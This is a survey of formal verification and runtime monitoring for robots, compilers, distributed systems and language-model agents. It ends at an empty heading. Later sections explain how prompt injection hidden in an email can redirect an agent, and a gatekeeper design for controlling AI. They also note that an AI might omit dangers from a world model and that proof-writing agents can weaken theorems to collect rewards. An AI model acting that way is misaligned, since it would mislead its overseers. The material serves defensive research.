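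*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Logic Shields* (2023) describes a shield that accepts uncertain readings. If a detector reports a 30% chance of an obstacle ahead, the shield makes the agent less likely to drive forward, instead of treating the path as either clear or blocked. This is a sensible use of the information, but the resulting risk estimate is only as accurate as the probability the detector reports.

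### SOTER and late fallbacks

A shield checks individual actions, whereas a Simplex design hands control to a fallback until the danger passes. *SOTER* (Desai, Ghosh and colleagues, 2018) presents a programming language for robots based on the Simplex design. The programmer supplies an untrusted controller, a safe controller and a definition of the safe states, and the compiler generates the program that switches between the two controllers.

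The switching program checks every $\Delta$ seconds whether *any* sequence of commands could take the robot out of the safe states within $2\Delta$. If so, it hands control to the fallback. It looks two periods ahead because its next check is $\Delta$ seconds away, and the fallback may then wait up to another $\Delta$ to run. Control returns to the untrusted program when the robot reaches a smaller set of states, from which no command could cause an accident within $2\Delta$.

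The safety theorem needs three conditions:

- All three programs run at least once every $\Delta$ seconds.
- The fallback keeps the robot safe from any safe state.
- No controller can leave the safe states within $2\Delta$ of starting in the smaller set.

The theorem requires no knowledge of the untrusted controller beyond the commands it can issue.

Desai and colleagues applied this to a drone that patrols a city. They protected the route planner, the flight controller and the battery management separately, and deliberately added bugs to the planner. All obstacles were fixed and known in advance, there was no wind, and they assumed the drone's position estimates were accurate within known bounds. On a short course, the untrusted flight controller alone took 10 seconds but could hit obstacles, the fallback alone took 24 seconds, and the combination took 14 seconds.

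The protected drone then flew in a simulator for 104 hours, covering about 1,500 kilometres. The fallbacks took over and averted a possible failure 109 times, and the untrusted programs were in control more than 96% of the time. The drone still crashed 34 times, or about once every three hours.

In all 34 crashes, the switching program made the right decision, but the operating system didn't run the fallback in time. The team had used the timers of an ordinary operating system, which doesn't guarantee when a program will run, so the theorem's first condition didn't hold. If the 109 successes don't include the crashes, the fallback failed on 34 of 143 demands, or 24%.

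Short delays matter at the drone's average speed of 4 metres per second. If the fallback starts half a second late, the drone travels 2 metres in the meantime. In the paper's sample code, the switching program runs every 150 milliseconds, so it looks 300 milliseconds ahead, or 1.2 metres of flight.

SOTER also includes a testing tool that tries running the programs in different orders, but only orders that keep them roughly in step, so it was unlikely to reveal a fallback that starts late. The proof and the design-time tests relied on the same timing assumption, which only the long simulation of the complete software showed could fail.

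Desai and colleagues believe that a real-time operating system, which guarantees when each program runs, would prevent these crashes. That is plausible because all 34 had the same cause. But if they repeated the 104 hours without a crash, the rule of three would only support a claim that the crash rate is below about one per 35 hours for a drone in still air with accurate position estimates.

### A verified racing car in a real hallway

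Engineers can also omit the fallback and verify the neural network itself in closed loop. Ivanov and colleagues (2019), in *Case Study*, attempted this for a small racing car that can reach 40 miles per hour. The car drives along a hallway with right-angled turns, at constant throttle to keep the proof manageable. A network steers it using only a laser scanner, which measures the distance to the walls in many directions.

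The team trained several networks by reinforcement learning in a simulator and verified that the car would be safe in the simulated hallway. They then ran the car in a real hallway of similar shape. *Data-Driven Modeling and Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems* (2023) traces the problems there to metal and other shiny surfaces, which reflected some of the laser beams so that the missing returns looked like gaps in the wall. A network that has learned to steer towards open space can steer towards these false gaps.

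When Ivanov's team covered the reflective surfaces, accidents fell significantly. Covering them doesn't change the network, the motor or the tyres, so the experiment shows that the sensor model was a major cause of the accidents. The TaxiNet team used similar reasoning when they replaced the network's estimates with the true position.

A typical sensor model shows why the proof didn't cover the reflections. *Risk Verification of Stochastic Systems with Neural Network Controllers* (2022) studies the same type of car and models each of 21 laser readings as the true distance plus a random error drawn evenly from a fixed range. If that range is ten centimetres, the model can't produce a reading of five metres for a wall one metre away.

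Widening the range to include reflections would make the model true, but no controller could be proved safe if every reading could be wrong by several metres. A better model would let a few beams fail completely while the others remain accurate. If up to three of the 21 beams can fail at once, there are 1,562 combinations of working and failed beams at every step, and about $10^{32}$ sequences over ten steps. A verifier can group many of these together, but each grouping loosens its bounds.

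Covering the walls made the hallway meet the proof's assumptions. A warehouse operator could do the same, but someone running a robot in a city could not cover every shop window.

### Monitoring the assumptions

If the assumptions of a proof can fail in use, a robot can monitor them while it runs. *Confidence Composition for Monitors of Verification Assumptions* (Ruchkin, Cleaveland, Ivanov and colleagues, 2021) presents a method for estimating the probability that the proof currently applies. When the estimate drops, the robot can switch to a backup or ask for help.

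Engineers first verify the system under explicit assumptions and write down how these combine, for example "the start was in the verified region *and* the vehicle moves as modelled". They then build a monitor for each assumption that estimates the probability that it holds, and calibrate the monitor on recorded data. A monitor is well calibrated if, when its estimate is 80%, the assumption holds about 80% of the time. Finally, they combine the monitors' estimates into one. If both assumptions have to hold, the simplest way is to multiply the two estimates.

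Ruchkin and colleagues prove limits on the error of the combined estimate under several conditions. The model has to include most of the ways the real system can be safe, and breaking an assumption should usually lead to a failure. Otherwise, low confidence in the proof wouldn't indicate danger. A guarantee against overconfidence doesn't need these two conditions, because the proof ensures that the system is safe whenever the assumptions hold. Both guarantees need the individual monitors to have bounded errors and the two assumptions to be independent once the combined estimate is known.

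The paper describes independence as a cautious assumption unless the violations share a cause. That is true for redundant sensors, as it was for the reactor's two channels, but the effect is reversed when both assumptions have to hold, as in the paper's two case studies. If each assumption holds 90% of the time, multiplying gives an 81% probability that both hold, while a shared cause of failure would raise the true figure to as much as 90%. The product is too optimistic only if one assumption tends to fail when the other holds.

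Even under all these conditions, the guarantee is fairly weak. If the two monitors' calibration errors are at most $e_1$ and $e_2$, and the product of their estimates is $x$, larger than both errors, then

$$P(\text{both assumptions hold}) \ge (x - e_1)(x - e_2).$$

If errors are at most five percentage points, the guaranteed probability is 72% for a combined estimate of 90%, but only 20% for a combined estimate of 50%.

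The first case study was the mountain car, a standard exercise in which a car with a weak engine must first roll back to gain enough speed to climb a hill. The car counted as safe if it reached the top within 110 steps. The proof covered certain combinations of starting position and sensor error, and it assumed the gentler of two possible slopes. Ruchkin and colleagues collected 2,002 runs.

In the second, a simulated underwater vehicle had to follow a pipeline and stay 10 to 50 metres from it for the next 30 seconds. In a third of the 194 runs, a fin got stuck and limited how sharply the vehicle could turn. One monitor estimated whether the proof applied from the vehicle's position, and the other estimated whether the vehicle was moving as the model predicted.

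The assumptions were good indicators of danger. When they failed, the mountain car succeeded only 18% of the time, and the underwater vehicle stayed safe only 6% of the time. Ruchkin and colleagues judged the monitors by how often they gave a higher estimate to a randomly chosen safe moment than to an unsafe one, a measure on which guessing would score 50%.

| | Mountain car | Underwater vehicle |
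|---|---|---|
| Monitor of the starting or current state | 70% | 80% |
| Monitor of the motion | 67% | 66% |
| Product of the two | 78% | 82% |
| Bayesian combination, fitted to joint data | 76% | 92% |

Combining the monitors helped in both cases. The Bayesian method did best for the underwater vehicle, but it requires data from both monitors running together, so teams can't develop the monitors separately. The product still misranked about one pair in five, which is a high error rate for a component that decides when to abandon a mission.

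The product could also be overconfident. When Ruchkin and colleagues sorted its estimates into ten ranges, the estimates in the worst range exceeded the actual frequency of safe outcomes by about 18 percentage points in both studies. They then recalibrated the monitors with a heavier penalty for overconfidence. This removed the overconfidence for the underwater vehicle but hardly changed the result for the mountain car, because the motion monitor had become more cautious on average but less cautious when it reported 90% or more, where caution matters most. They suggest using such estimates as an early warning rather than as the final verdict on safety.

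### Checking learned certificates at run time

The winning region of a shield is a list of states, which becomes too long to be practical for a robot with many continuous variables. Researchers therefore often train a neural network to describe the safe region with a function called a barrier certificate. In one common version, the certificate $B$ assigns each state a number that is negative in all unsafe states and zero or more in all starting states. If $B$ can never become negative as the system moves, the system stays safe. But a learned certificate may violate these conditions in some states, and verifying it for every state can take too long.

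*Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically* (Henzinger, Kueffner and Yu, 2025) describes a monitor that checks the certificate only where the system could soon be. At each step, the monitor calculates all states that the system could reach within a set time, given the limits on its engines. If none is unsafe, the system continues. Otherwise, the monitor verifies the certificate along the part of the safe region's boundary that the system could reach, and triggers a fail-safe if it finds a violation.

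This takes much less work than a full verification. A simple grid over a six-dimensional space, with 100 points per dimension, has $10^{12}$ points, whereas a single path through the space may need only about 100. The monitor has to check more than one path because the controller's future commands are unknown, but it still covers only a small part of the space.

In a simulation of one satellite approaching another, the monitor found violations during flight in a certificate that a leading verification program had failed to settle within two hours. For all the certificates tested, the monitor needed less than 16 milliseconds per step on average, while the satellite's controller acts every 100 milliseconds.

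The monitor flagged 5 of 323 simulated approaches with the unsettled certificate when it looked 4 seconds ahead, and 164 when it looked 20 seconds ahead. A flag means the certificate is wrong at some state the satellite could reach, but the satellite itself may be in no danger.

Henzinger and colleagues prove that the monitor warns in time, provided that every check finishes before the next reading. Checks take 16 milliseconds on average, which leaves a comfortable margin but doesn't establish the longest time a check can take. SOTER's 34 crashes happened when the same kind of timing assumption failed. The monitor also needs a correct model of the satellite's motion. Henzinger and colleagues warn that a fail-safe may come too late if the system is already close to leaving the safe region.

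The method in *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates* (Cao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) needs no model of the motion. It uses a version of the certificate for systems with random disturbances, in which $B$ must be nonnegative, be at least 1 in every unsafe state, and not increase on average from one step to the next. If these conditions hold, a system that starts in a state with $B = 0.05$ stays safe with probability at least 95%.

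Their monitor tests whether $B$ really doesn't increase on average. It works like a gambler who starts with a stake of 1 and bets at each step that $B$ will rise. If $B_t$ is the value at step $t$ and $\lambda_t$ is the size of the bet placed then, the gambler's wealth after $t$ steps is

$$M_t = \prod_{s=1}^{t}\big(1 + \lambda_{s-1}(B_s - B_{s-1})\big).$$

If the certificate is valid, the gambler can't expect to gain, whatever the betting strategy. A theorem known as Ville's inequality then limits the chance that the wealth *ever* reaches 20 to one in 20. An alarm at that level therefore has a false alarm probability of at most 5% per run, even though the monitor checks the result after every step. (Repeating an ordinary 5% test after every step would produce many more false alarms.)

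The guarantee doesn't cover how many real dangers the monitor catches. Evidence takes time to accumulate. If each step multiplies the wealth by 1.1, the wealth takes 32 steps to reach 20. Cao and colleagues stress that the monitor detects evidence against the certificate and doesn't predict accidents, so a robot can approach an unsafe state without setting off an alarm.

The experiment used a robot arm controlled by $\pi_{0.5}$, a large model that turns camera images and written instructions into movements. The arm had to open a drawer, put a bowl on a plate and place a wine bottle on a rack. In 180 runs, the team introduced faults, such as rotating every horizontal movement command by 90 degrees or pushing the hand with a constant force. When the monitor raised an alarm, the arm stopped and locked its brakes.

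The arm left its permitted workspace in 83 of the 180 runs (46%) without the stop and in 19 (11%) with it. In most of the remaining failures, the arm left the workspace within 35 to 39 steps, which was too fast for the monitor.

To get this result, the team lowered the alarm threshold at the start of each run, which weakens the guarantee. Their settings raise the proved limit on false alarms from 10% to about 27% per run, although no alarms occurred in the fault-free runs. With a constant threshold, which keeps the 10% limit, the arm left the workspace in 22% of the faulty runs.

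Stopping the arm keeps it in the workspace but doesn't get the bottle onto the rack. The arm completed its task in only 12 of the faulty runs without the stop and 10 with it. Cao and colleagues then used the recorded runs to correct the model's movements, after which the arm completed 101 of the 180 tasks and left the workspace once. They tested the corrected model with the same kinds of fault and the same starting positions, so it could still fail under a new kind of fault.

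## Verified software inside unverified systems

SOTER's drone crashed because an ordinary operating system failed to run a proved design on time. The best evidence on how often faults lie outside the proof in this way comes from conventional software. When a conventional program gives a wrong answer, engineers can usually trace it to particular lines and check whether a proof covered them, whereas after a robot crashes they may not be able to tell whether the sensor, the model or the network failed. Researchers have therefore been able to count the faults inside and outside the proved parts of conventional programs.

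### A verified compiler

A compiler translates a program from a language such as C into instructions for a processor. If the translation is wrong, a proof about the original program may not hold for the translated one. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011), in *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, spent three years testing compilers with Csmith, a tool that writes random C programs. C leaves the result of many operations undefined, so Csmith generates only programs with one correct output. The team translated each program with several compilers and compared the outputs of the translated programs. If one compiler's version gave a different output from the majority, that compiler was probably wrong.

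They reported more than 325 new bugs to 11 development teams. Every compiler they tested crashed on some valid programs and silently mistranslated others.

One of the 11 was CompCert, which comes with a machine-checked proof that the translated program behaves like the original. The proof didn't cover the front end, which reads the C code and works out the type of each value. Yang and colleagues found six bugs there that produced wrong translations. In one, CompCert got the comparison "−1 is at most 1" wrong because it treated −1 as a huge positive number.

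Two more bugs came from CompCert's model of the PowerPC processor, which left out a limit on the size of an offset. CompCert generated an instruction with an offset of −44,432, but the instruction's 16-bit offset field can't hold a number below −32,768. The assembler, the next tool in the chain, rejected the instruction, so the mistake did no harm.

After about six CPU-years of testing, the team had found no wrong translations in the proved middle part of CompCert, which transforms and optimises the program. All the other compilers tested had bugs in that part. CompCert's main developer then extended the proof to some of the front end, and by early 2011 the development version was the only compiler tested in which Csmith could find no wrong translations.

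Testing alone can also achieve a great deal. In a run of a million random programs generated by Csmith, version 2.8 of the conventional compiler LLVM mistranslated only about two. But LLVM's developers had been fixing the bugs that Csmith finds, and Csmith's programs contain no strings, floating-point numbers or recursion. CompCert's proof isn't limited to the kinds of program that Csmith generates.

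### Three verified distributed systems

A distributed system keeps copies of the same data on several servers, which have to stay consistent even when servers crash and messages go missing or arrive twice. The protocols for this are notoriously hard to program. Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, examined three research prototypes, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, whose developers had proved that the code implements its protocol correctly. The team read the code and the specifications, and ran the systems while a tool duplicated messages, cut disk writes short and produced system errors. They found 16 faults:

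| Location | Faults | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Assumptions about unverified parts | 11 | A restarting server can't open its saved data, assumes there is none and carries on without it |
| Specification | 2 | A check in a client program tests a condition that is always true |
| Verification tools | 3 | The prover crashes, and the build tool reports that the program is correct |

They found no faults in the protocols, although they spent more than eight months on the study and looked for protocol faults in particular.

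The 11 faults in the first row involve a thin layer of code that connects the proved part to the network and the disk. Verdi's developers assumed that a single read from the network would return a whole request. Chapar's proof assumed a reliable network, but its servers sent messages by a method that can lose or repeat them. IronFleet had the least unverified code and no faults of this kind.

One of the 11 is hard to classify. When a Verdi server fell more than 500,000 requests behind, a function generated from verified code ran out of memory and crashed another server. The proof covered the function's results but not the memory it needed.

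The other specification fault shows how a proof can miss a requirement. Fonseca and colleagues changed seven lines of IronFleet so that it no longer filtered out repeated requests, and the verifier still accepted it. A bank using the altered version could carry out the same transfer twice. IronFleet's developers replied that they knew about the omission and didn't consider it a bug.

The faults in the tools were simpler than the rounding errors that affect verifiers for neural networks. IronFleet's package contained incompatible libraries, which made the prover crash. The build tool read the verifier's first message, missed the one about the crash and reported success. It would have accepted any program, even one that asserted something false.

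Nearly all these faults lay in a few hundred lines of code at the boundary, so testing could concentrate on that code. Fonseca and colleagues built tools that test this layer against the proof's assumptions about it, disable parts of the program to see whether it still passes verification, and check that the verifier rejects bad programs. The tools automatically detect 13 of the 16 faults.

### A helicopter under attack

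The US defence research agency DARPA tested how verified software holds up against deliberate attack, which random tests and code reviews don't show. The programme, called HACMS, used a quadcopter and Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a full-sized helicopter that can fly without a pilot. *A Formal Approach to Constructing Secure Air Vehicle Software*, by Cofer, Gacek and colleagues, reports that at the start of the programme, a red team of professional hackers broke into the helicopter's software within an hour.

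The new design relied on seL4, a verified kernel (the core of an operating system) with about 10,000 lines of code. *The HACMS program* (Fisher, Launchbury and Richards, 2017) reports that seL4 took two person-years to design and write and another 11 to prove correct. The kernel guarantees that no program can change data unless the system's access policy allows it (Klein, Andronick and colleagues, *Formally Verified Software in the Real World*). Like the Simplex theorem, this guarantee holds whatever the untrusted program does. Boeing's engineers put the camera software and a complete Linux system into an isolated partition. They also rewrote the software that checks commands from the ground.

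The red team had six weeks and all the source code and design documents, but couldn't break in remotely. After receiving administrator rights inside the camera partition, they could destroy the camera software but couldn't get out of the partition or disturb the flight. In February 2017, malicious camera software and a virus on a USB stick attacked the helicopter in flight, with a safety pilot on board. Some subsystems failed, but the helicopter flew its course safely. DARPA's *HACMS* reports that hackers at the DEF CON conference later failed to break into the quadcopter.

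This is impressive evidence for isolation, but the attacks had limits. The programme assumed that the hardware was correct and excluded radio jamming and attackers who steal an operator's identity. *UAV Resilience Against Stealthy Attacks* (2025) describes another kind of attack that threatens the HACMS approach when it is used alone. Six weeks of failed attempts are also not a random sample of attacks, so the rule of three gives no bound on the next attacker's chance of success.

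Much of the helicopter's software had no full proof of correctness. The flight computer ran a commercial operating system that had no such proof. Engineers wrote many other components in Ivory, a language that prevents memory errors but doesn't guarantee that a program does the right thing. Klein and colleagues say the argument connecting the proofs to the security of the whole system was still informal.

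The result also doesn't separate the effect of the proofs from the effect of the redesign. The engineers had divided the software into partitions, added authentication and replaced old code, all of which would have helped with an unverified kernel too. To measure what the proofs added, the red team would have had to attack a second helicopter with the same partitions and an unverified kernel.

Isolation solves only part of the problem for a learned component. A hacked camera can still send false data through its permitted channel, and Klein and colleagues note that the receiving software has to check it. If the camera fed a neural network that chose the route, the network could steer the helicopter into a hill even if seL4 worked perfectly. HACMS therefore added a verified geofence, which overrides other commands to keep the helicopter inside a permitted area.

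### Do people find faults only where they look?

In all three studies, the proved code behaved as proved, and the known faults were near its boundaries with the rest of the system. A sceptic could reply that faults in the proved code may have been missed, because few people look hard at code with a proof.

The compiler study is the best answer to this objection. Yang and colleagues designed Csmith to test the middle part of a compiler, which is the part CompCert's proof covers. Csmith found many bugs there in other compilers but none in CompCert. The wrong translations it did find in CompCert were in the front end, even though Csmith is weaker at testing the finer points of that part.

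The absence of protocol bugs among the 16 found in the verified distributed systems is weaker evidence for verification than it first appears. Fonseca and colleagues also sampled a year of bug reports from four unverified systems, and only 12 of the 555 bugs were in the protocols. If verification made no difference and the same share applied, 16 bugs would include no protocol bugs about 70% of the time.

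But many of those 555 bugs were in features that the prototypes lack, such as management tools. Among bugs in communication, recovery, logging and the protocols, 12 of 58 were in the protocols. At that rate, there is only about an 8% chance that none of 11 bugs would be in the protocols. This suggests that verification helped, though Fonseca and colleagues warn against comparing bug counts between prototypes and mature products. Their long search for protocol bugs, which found none, is better evidence than either calculation.

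In *Empirical Study on the Correctness of, Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, a post to a system safety mailing list, Jones (2017) objects instead to the lack of a comparison with systems that developers checked by other methods at the same cost. None of the three studies makes this comparison, so an engineer can't use them to decide whether 11 person-years of proof would be better spent on testing.

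In *Verification Theatre*, Kobeissi (2026) describes 13 vulnerabilities that formal verification had not prevented in two cryptographic libraries, libcrux and hpke-rs. Nine were in unverified code, including one that caused decryption failures in the messaging app Signal. Cryspen, the company behind libcrux, replied in *The strengths and limits of formal verification* that not all of the library is verified yet, that its documentation lists which parts are, and that nobody had found bugs in the verified code.

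Symbolic Software, Kobeissi's company, disputes that in *We Found Bugs in CE Labs' Verified Code* (2026). By April it had counted 16 vulnerabilities across six projects. *The Verification Facade* (2026), also from Symbolic Software, lists wrong specifications, false proofs and unsound axioms among the causes. An unsound axiom is a false statement that the proof checker accepts without proof, and anything derived from it may be false too. If these findings are right, users can't rely on a file's "verified" label without also checking the specification and axioms behind it.

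### Proofs written by AI

The work of writing proofs used to limit verification to small, important programs such as seL4. AI is now removing that limit. For example, a coding tool wrote the proofs for ScenicProver's drone in a few minutes. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) describes an engineer at Anthropic who had Claude Opus 5.5 translate one of the company's software kits into formal languages and look for problems. A couple of short prompts produced 16 sets of fixes for real bugs.

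Tolmach and Klaus, who work for a verification company, welcome this as a way to find bugs. But they argue that it doesn't show that the code is correct, because the difficulty has moved from the proof to the model and the specification.

A proof about a formal model can be valid even if the model doesn't match the program. When researchers asked Claude for a formal model of etcd, a widely used distributed database, it returned essentially the textbook version of the protocol. The model passed every check but had little to do with etcd's code. Formal models written by leading AI systems scored nearly 100% on syntax but only about 46% on agreement with the program.

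Theorems can go wrong in the same way. Researchers gave an AI system the deliberately false step that if $3^x = 5$, then $3^{x+2} = 51$. The right answer is $9 \times 5 = 45$. The AI's formal version declared $x$ to be a natural number, but no natural number satisfies $3^x = 5$. Anything follows logically from an impossible assumption, so the false step became provable.

In another study, 89.5% of an AI agent's formal statements compiled, but only 60.5% were faithful to the original, so about a third of those that compiled did not match the original's meaning. Using a second AI as a reviewer helps only partly, since AI judges in a further study missed a quarter of the faulty specifications. An agent rewarded for finished proofs also has an incentive to weaken a theorem until it can prove it.

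Some of the remedies are forms of testing. Engineers can run the formal model and the real program on the same random inputs and compare the results, much as Yang and colleagues compared compilers. They can also break the program on purpose and see whether the proof still succeeds, as Fonseca and colleagues did with IronFleet. AI makes this second test more practical because it can try to prove thousands of broken versions correct. However, the second test can't reveal a requirement that was forgotten in both the program and the specification.

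### The gatekeeper proposal

If AI can write proofs easily, engineers might also use them to control advanced AI systems. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple et al., 2024) proposed a design with three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect its surroundings, a safety specification defines which outcomes are acceptable, and a verifier checks a proof that the AI meets the specification in that model. ARIA (2025), the British research agency that funded work on the idea, uses the term "gatekeeper" for AI that controls the risks of other AI agents in this way.

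A permission checker for a language-model agent can apply fixed rules to each command, whereas a gatekeeper has to predict what an action will lead to. Since nobody knows exactly how the world works, the world model has to include its own uncertainty. One way is to use a set $\mathcal{M}$ of possible models and allow an action $a$ only if the risk is small in all of them:

$$\max_{m \in \mathcal{M}} P_m(\text{harm} \mid a) \le \varepsilon.$$

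Suppose an AI proposes rerouting power in an electricity grid, and the limit $\varepsilon$ is one in 10,000. The risk of a blackout is one in a million under one model and one in 1,000 under another, which includes a rare fault. The gatekeeper blocks the action because the second estimate exceeds the limit. If engineers instead gave the second model a weight of 1% and averaged the two, the risk would be about one in 90,000 and the action would go ahead.

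Neither calculation covers a danger that is missing from every model. If $\delta$ is the probability that no model in the set is adequate for the situation, then, assuming the worst in that case,

$$P(\text{harm}) \le \varepsilon + \delta.$$

The term $\delta$ plays the same role as the common-cause term $C$ in the reactor argument. If $\delta$ is 1%, proving that the risk within the models is one in a million still leaves an overall bound of about 1%. A proof can reduce $\varepsilon$, but evidence about $\delta$ has to come from observing the world.

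Critics therefore doubt that anyone can build good enough models of people, economies or living cells. Supporters reply that a model need only cover the task at hand and can be crude if it errs on the side of caution. A monitor can also compare events with the model's predictions and hand control to a backup when the two differ. This answer is reasonable for a power grid with a safe backup controller, but much less convincing for an action that can't be undone, such as publishing instructions for a weapon, because the monitor would detect the mistake too late.

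Writing the specification is just as difficult, because no one has a mathematical definition of harm that covers everything an AI might do. Supporters would start with narrower tasks, where engineers can state limits on voltage or drug doses. That makes the proposal more practical but leaves out general-purpose assistants, whose range of possible actions is the main reason for wanting a gatekeeper.

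AI would also have to help write the world model, and it could leave out a danger by mistake or on purpose. People would have to review the model themselves, but a model of a national grid may be too large for them to review well.

### ARIA's change of course

ARIA's £59 million Safeguarded AI programme set out in 2024 to show that gatekeepers could work in practice. ARIA planned to award £18 million of this to a non-profit organisation that would develop the machine learning. It later stopped the selection, and explained why in an interview published in November 2025 (ARIA, 2025). The programme's leaders now expected many of the necessary abilities to appear in commercial AI anyway, and thought they would more likely than not select no team.

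Ammann, who now directs the programme, writes in its May 2026 thesis, *Safeguarded AI*, that the £18 million will go into open-source tools that let large numbers of AI agents write and check proofs. The original plan also aimed to build a consensus that powerful AI should be deployed only behind gatekeepers. Ammann considers timely international agreement on this less likely, and has shifted the focus to making society more resilient.

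The first applications are in cybersecurity, with HACMS as the precedent. This is a more modest goal, because verifying security software doesn't require a model of everything an AI might affect. A verified kernel would limit what a hostile AI could do to the computer it runs on, but it wouldn't stop the AI from manipulating a person or misusing its legitimate access.

Ammann expects that as AI takes over the proofs, trust will concentrate in the specifications and assumptions, and part of the programme develops ways for people to inspect both. The programme's approach is meant to work without blind trust in AI agents, but she lists as an open question how far they can help if they aren't reliable or aligned with human aims.

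According to ARIA's programme page, *Safeguarded AI*, teams will build security-critical components in eight-week cycles, with proofs of their main security properties and clearly stated assumptions. A central red team will then attack each component. If ARIA publishes where every successful attack got in, researchers will be able to check whether faults still occur mostly at the boundaries of verified components when AI has written the proofs.

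## Language-model agents behind a rule-based permission checker

A permission checker applies fixed rules to each command before the command runs. It needs no world model, so it is much easier to build than a gatekeeper. Developers now use such checkers for agents, which are language models that read email, edit files or make payments by calling software functions known as tools.

The main danger is prompt injection. A language model receives its instructions and the material it works on as text, and it can't reliably tell them apart. If someone hides an instruction in an email, an agent summarising the inbox may carry it out, using all the access its user has given it.

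Developers can train a model to ignore hidden instructions or add a learned detector, but both work only some of the time. If a detector independently catches each hidden instruction 99% of the time, an attacker who sends 100 different ones has a 63% chance of getting at least one through.

Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind took another approach in 2025 with CaMeL, a system that limits what can happen if hidden text fools a model.

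### One request, step by step

Suppose a user asks an agent to send the budget document to the address in Bob's latest email. In an ordinary agent, the same model reads the request and the email and then decides what to do, so text in the email can change its decision.

CaMeL divides the work between two models and an interpreter, a conventional program that runs code. As Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026) explain in *CaMeLoT*, a planning model sees only the user's request and writes a short program in a restricted form of Python. For this request, the program might look like this:

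```
email    = latest_email(sender="Bob")
address  = ask_reader(email, "Which address does Bob give?")
document = open_file("budget")
send_email(to=address, attachment=document)
```

The interpreter runs the program line by line. On the second line it calls a separate reading model, which receives the email but has no tools. The reading model can only return a value, here an address. The interpreter stores the value and doesn't pass it to the planning model.

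The interpreter also records where each value came from and who may read it:

| Value | Source | Permitted readers |
|---|---|---|
| Email | Bob | The user and Bob |
| Address | Bob's email, through the reading model | The user and Bob |
| Document | The user's files | The user and the finance team |

Before every tool call, the interpreter runs a policy, a small function that examines the tool, its arguments and these records, and allows or denies the call. Suppose the email policy requires every recipient to be a permitted reader of the attachment. The interpreter allows the email if Bob gave the address of someone on the finance team, but blocks it if hidden text led the reading model to return a stranger's address.

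Without the policy, the interpreter would have sent the document to the stranger. Writing the plan in advance stops the email from adding a step, such as deleting a file, but it doesn't protect the values that the planned steps use.

### What CaMeL guarantees

*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) defines the guarantee about steps as control-flow integrity. The agent's tool calls must follow a program that depends only on the user's request and other trusted information. Untrusted data may still select a branch of that program. For example, a program might book a room if Bob accepts and send a reminder if he doesn't. Bob's email determines which of the two happens, but it can't cause any other action.

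CaMeL's other guarantee is that every tool call has passed the policy. Both guarantees follow from how the system's parts fit together, but nobody has proved a theorem about the actual system. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, note that CaMeL's developers called a formal treatment a "crucial direction" for further work. For now, the guarantees depend on the interpreter's code, and Garby and colleagues found cases in which it doesn't track labels correctly.

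The guarantees also cover only one agent at a time. When agents call one another, each treats its caller as its user and trusts what the caller passes on. Each agent's contract guarantees integrity only if its instructions are trustworthy, and another agent can break that assumption. Peters-Gill and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, a hierarchy of agents that reads any untrusted data lacks control-flow integrity even if each agent has it individually. They restore it by sending instructions and data through separate channels and keeping labels attached to data as it passes between agents.

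### Labels for trust and secrecy

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues at Microsoft, 2025) presents FIDES. Its planning model chooses the next tool call after each result, as in an ordinary agent, instead of fixing the whole plan in advance. But if a result is less trusted or more secret than what the model has already seen, FIDES can store it in a variable and show the model only the variable's name. The model can pass that name to another tool without reading the contents.

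Every piece of data has a trust label and a secrecy label, which can be a list of permitted readers. If Ann, Ben and Cy may read one document, and Ben, Cy and Di may read another, only Ben and Cy may read a summary of both. The summary is untrusted if either document is.

Costa and colleagues describe two basic policies. A consequential action, such as a payment, may go ahead only if the decision to take it and all its arguments are trusted. Data with permitted readers $S$ may enter a channel that a group $R$ can read only if

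$$R \subseteq S.$$

For the budget request, FIDES would keep Bob's email in one variable and have an isolated model extract the address into a second. The decision to send the document is trusted because it comes from the user, but the address is untrusted because it comes from Bob's email. The policy on consequential actions would therefore block the outgoing email even if the address were correct. If only the secrecy policy applied, the document could go to anyone on its list of readers. Someone has to decide which policy suits the office, and the system's guarantee is compatible with either.

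Sometimes the planning model needs information from the hidden data to continue. FIDES lets it query the isolated model and restricts the form of the answer, for example to a yes or no on whether an email contains a meeting request. That answer carries one bit, which is unlikely to work as an injected instruction, so a policy may let the planning model receive it and still take actions.

The formal guarantee of FIDES is a property called explicit secrecy. Let $g$ be the combined effect of the steps the agent took on all stored data, and let $d_1$ and $d_2$ be any two starting states that differ only in their secrets. Explicit secrecy requires that

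$$g(d_1) =_{\text{public}} g(d_2),$$

which means that the same steps leave the same public data in both cases. The agent therefore can't copy a secret directly into a public place. But the definition takes the steps as given, and the steps themselves can reveal something. A colleague who sees that the assistant has cancelled a trip may guess what was in a private email. Costa and colleagues argue that ruling this out as well would mean forbidding nearly all public actions once the agent has read anything secret.

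The written argument covers a particular agent loop and treats the language model as a deterministic function, although the output of real models is usually partly random.

### A guarantee checked in Lean

Garby and colleagues designed LLMbda, a small programming language for agents, and proved a stronger property of it in the proof assistant Lean. For an observer who may see only public data, changing the secrets doesn't change the probability of anything the observer sees, except through whether the program finishes. The same theorem covers trust, so untrusted data can't influence anything labelled as trusted. The theorem allows for models with random outputs and applies to every program in the language, including programs that a model writes while the agent is running. The verified interpreter is also the software that calls the model, so the proof covers the software in use.

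A rule this strict would block the budget request, because the address comes from an untrusted email. LLMbda therefore lets a plan endorse data, which means explicitly marking it as trusted. Endorsement weakens the guarantee about trust, but a second theorem shows it leaves the guarantee about secrecy intact. The planning model writes its endorsements before it has seen any untrusted data.

| System | Guarantee | Basis |
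|---|---|---|
| CaMeL | Untrusted data can't add steps to the plan, and every tool call passes the policy | By construction |
| FIDES | The agent's steps don't copy secrets directly into public places | Written proof |
| LLMbda | Secret data doesn't affect what outsiders see, and untrusted data doesn't affect trusted results unless the plan endorses it | Machine-checked proof |

All three depend on people labelling the data sources correctly and putting a check in front of every sensitive tool.

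### Measuring usefulness

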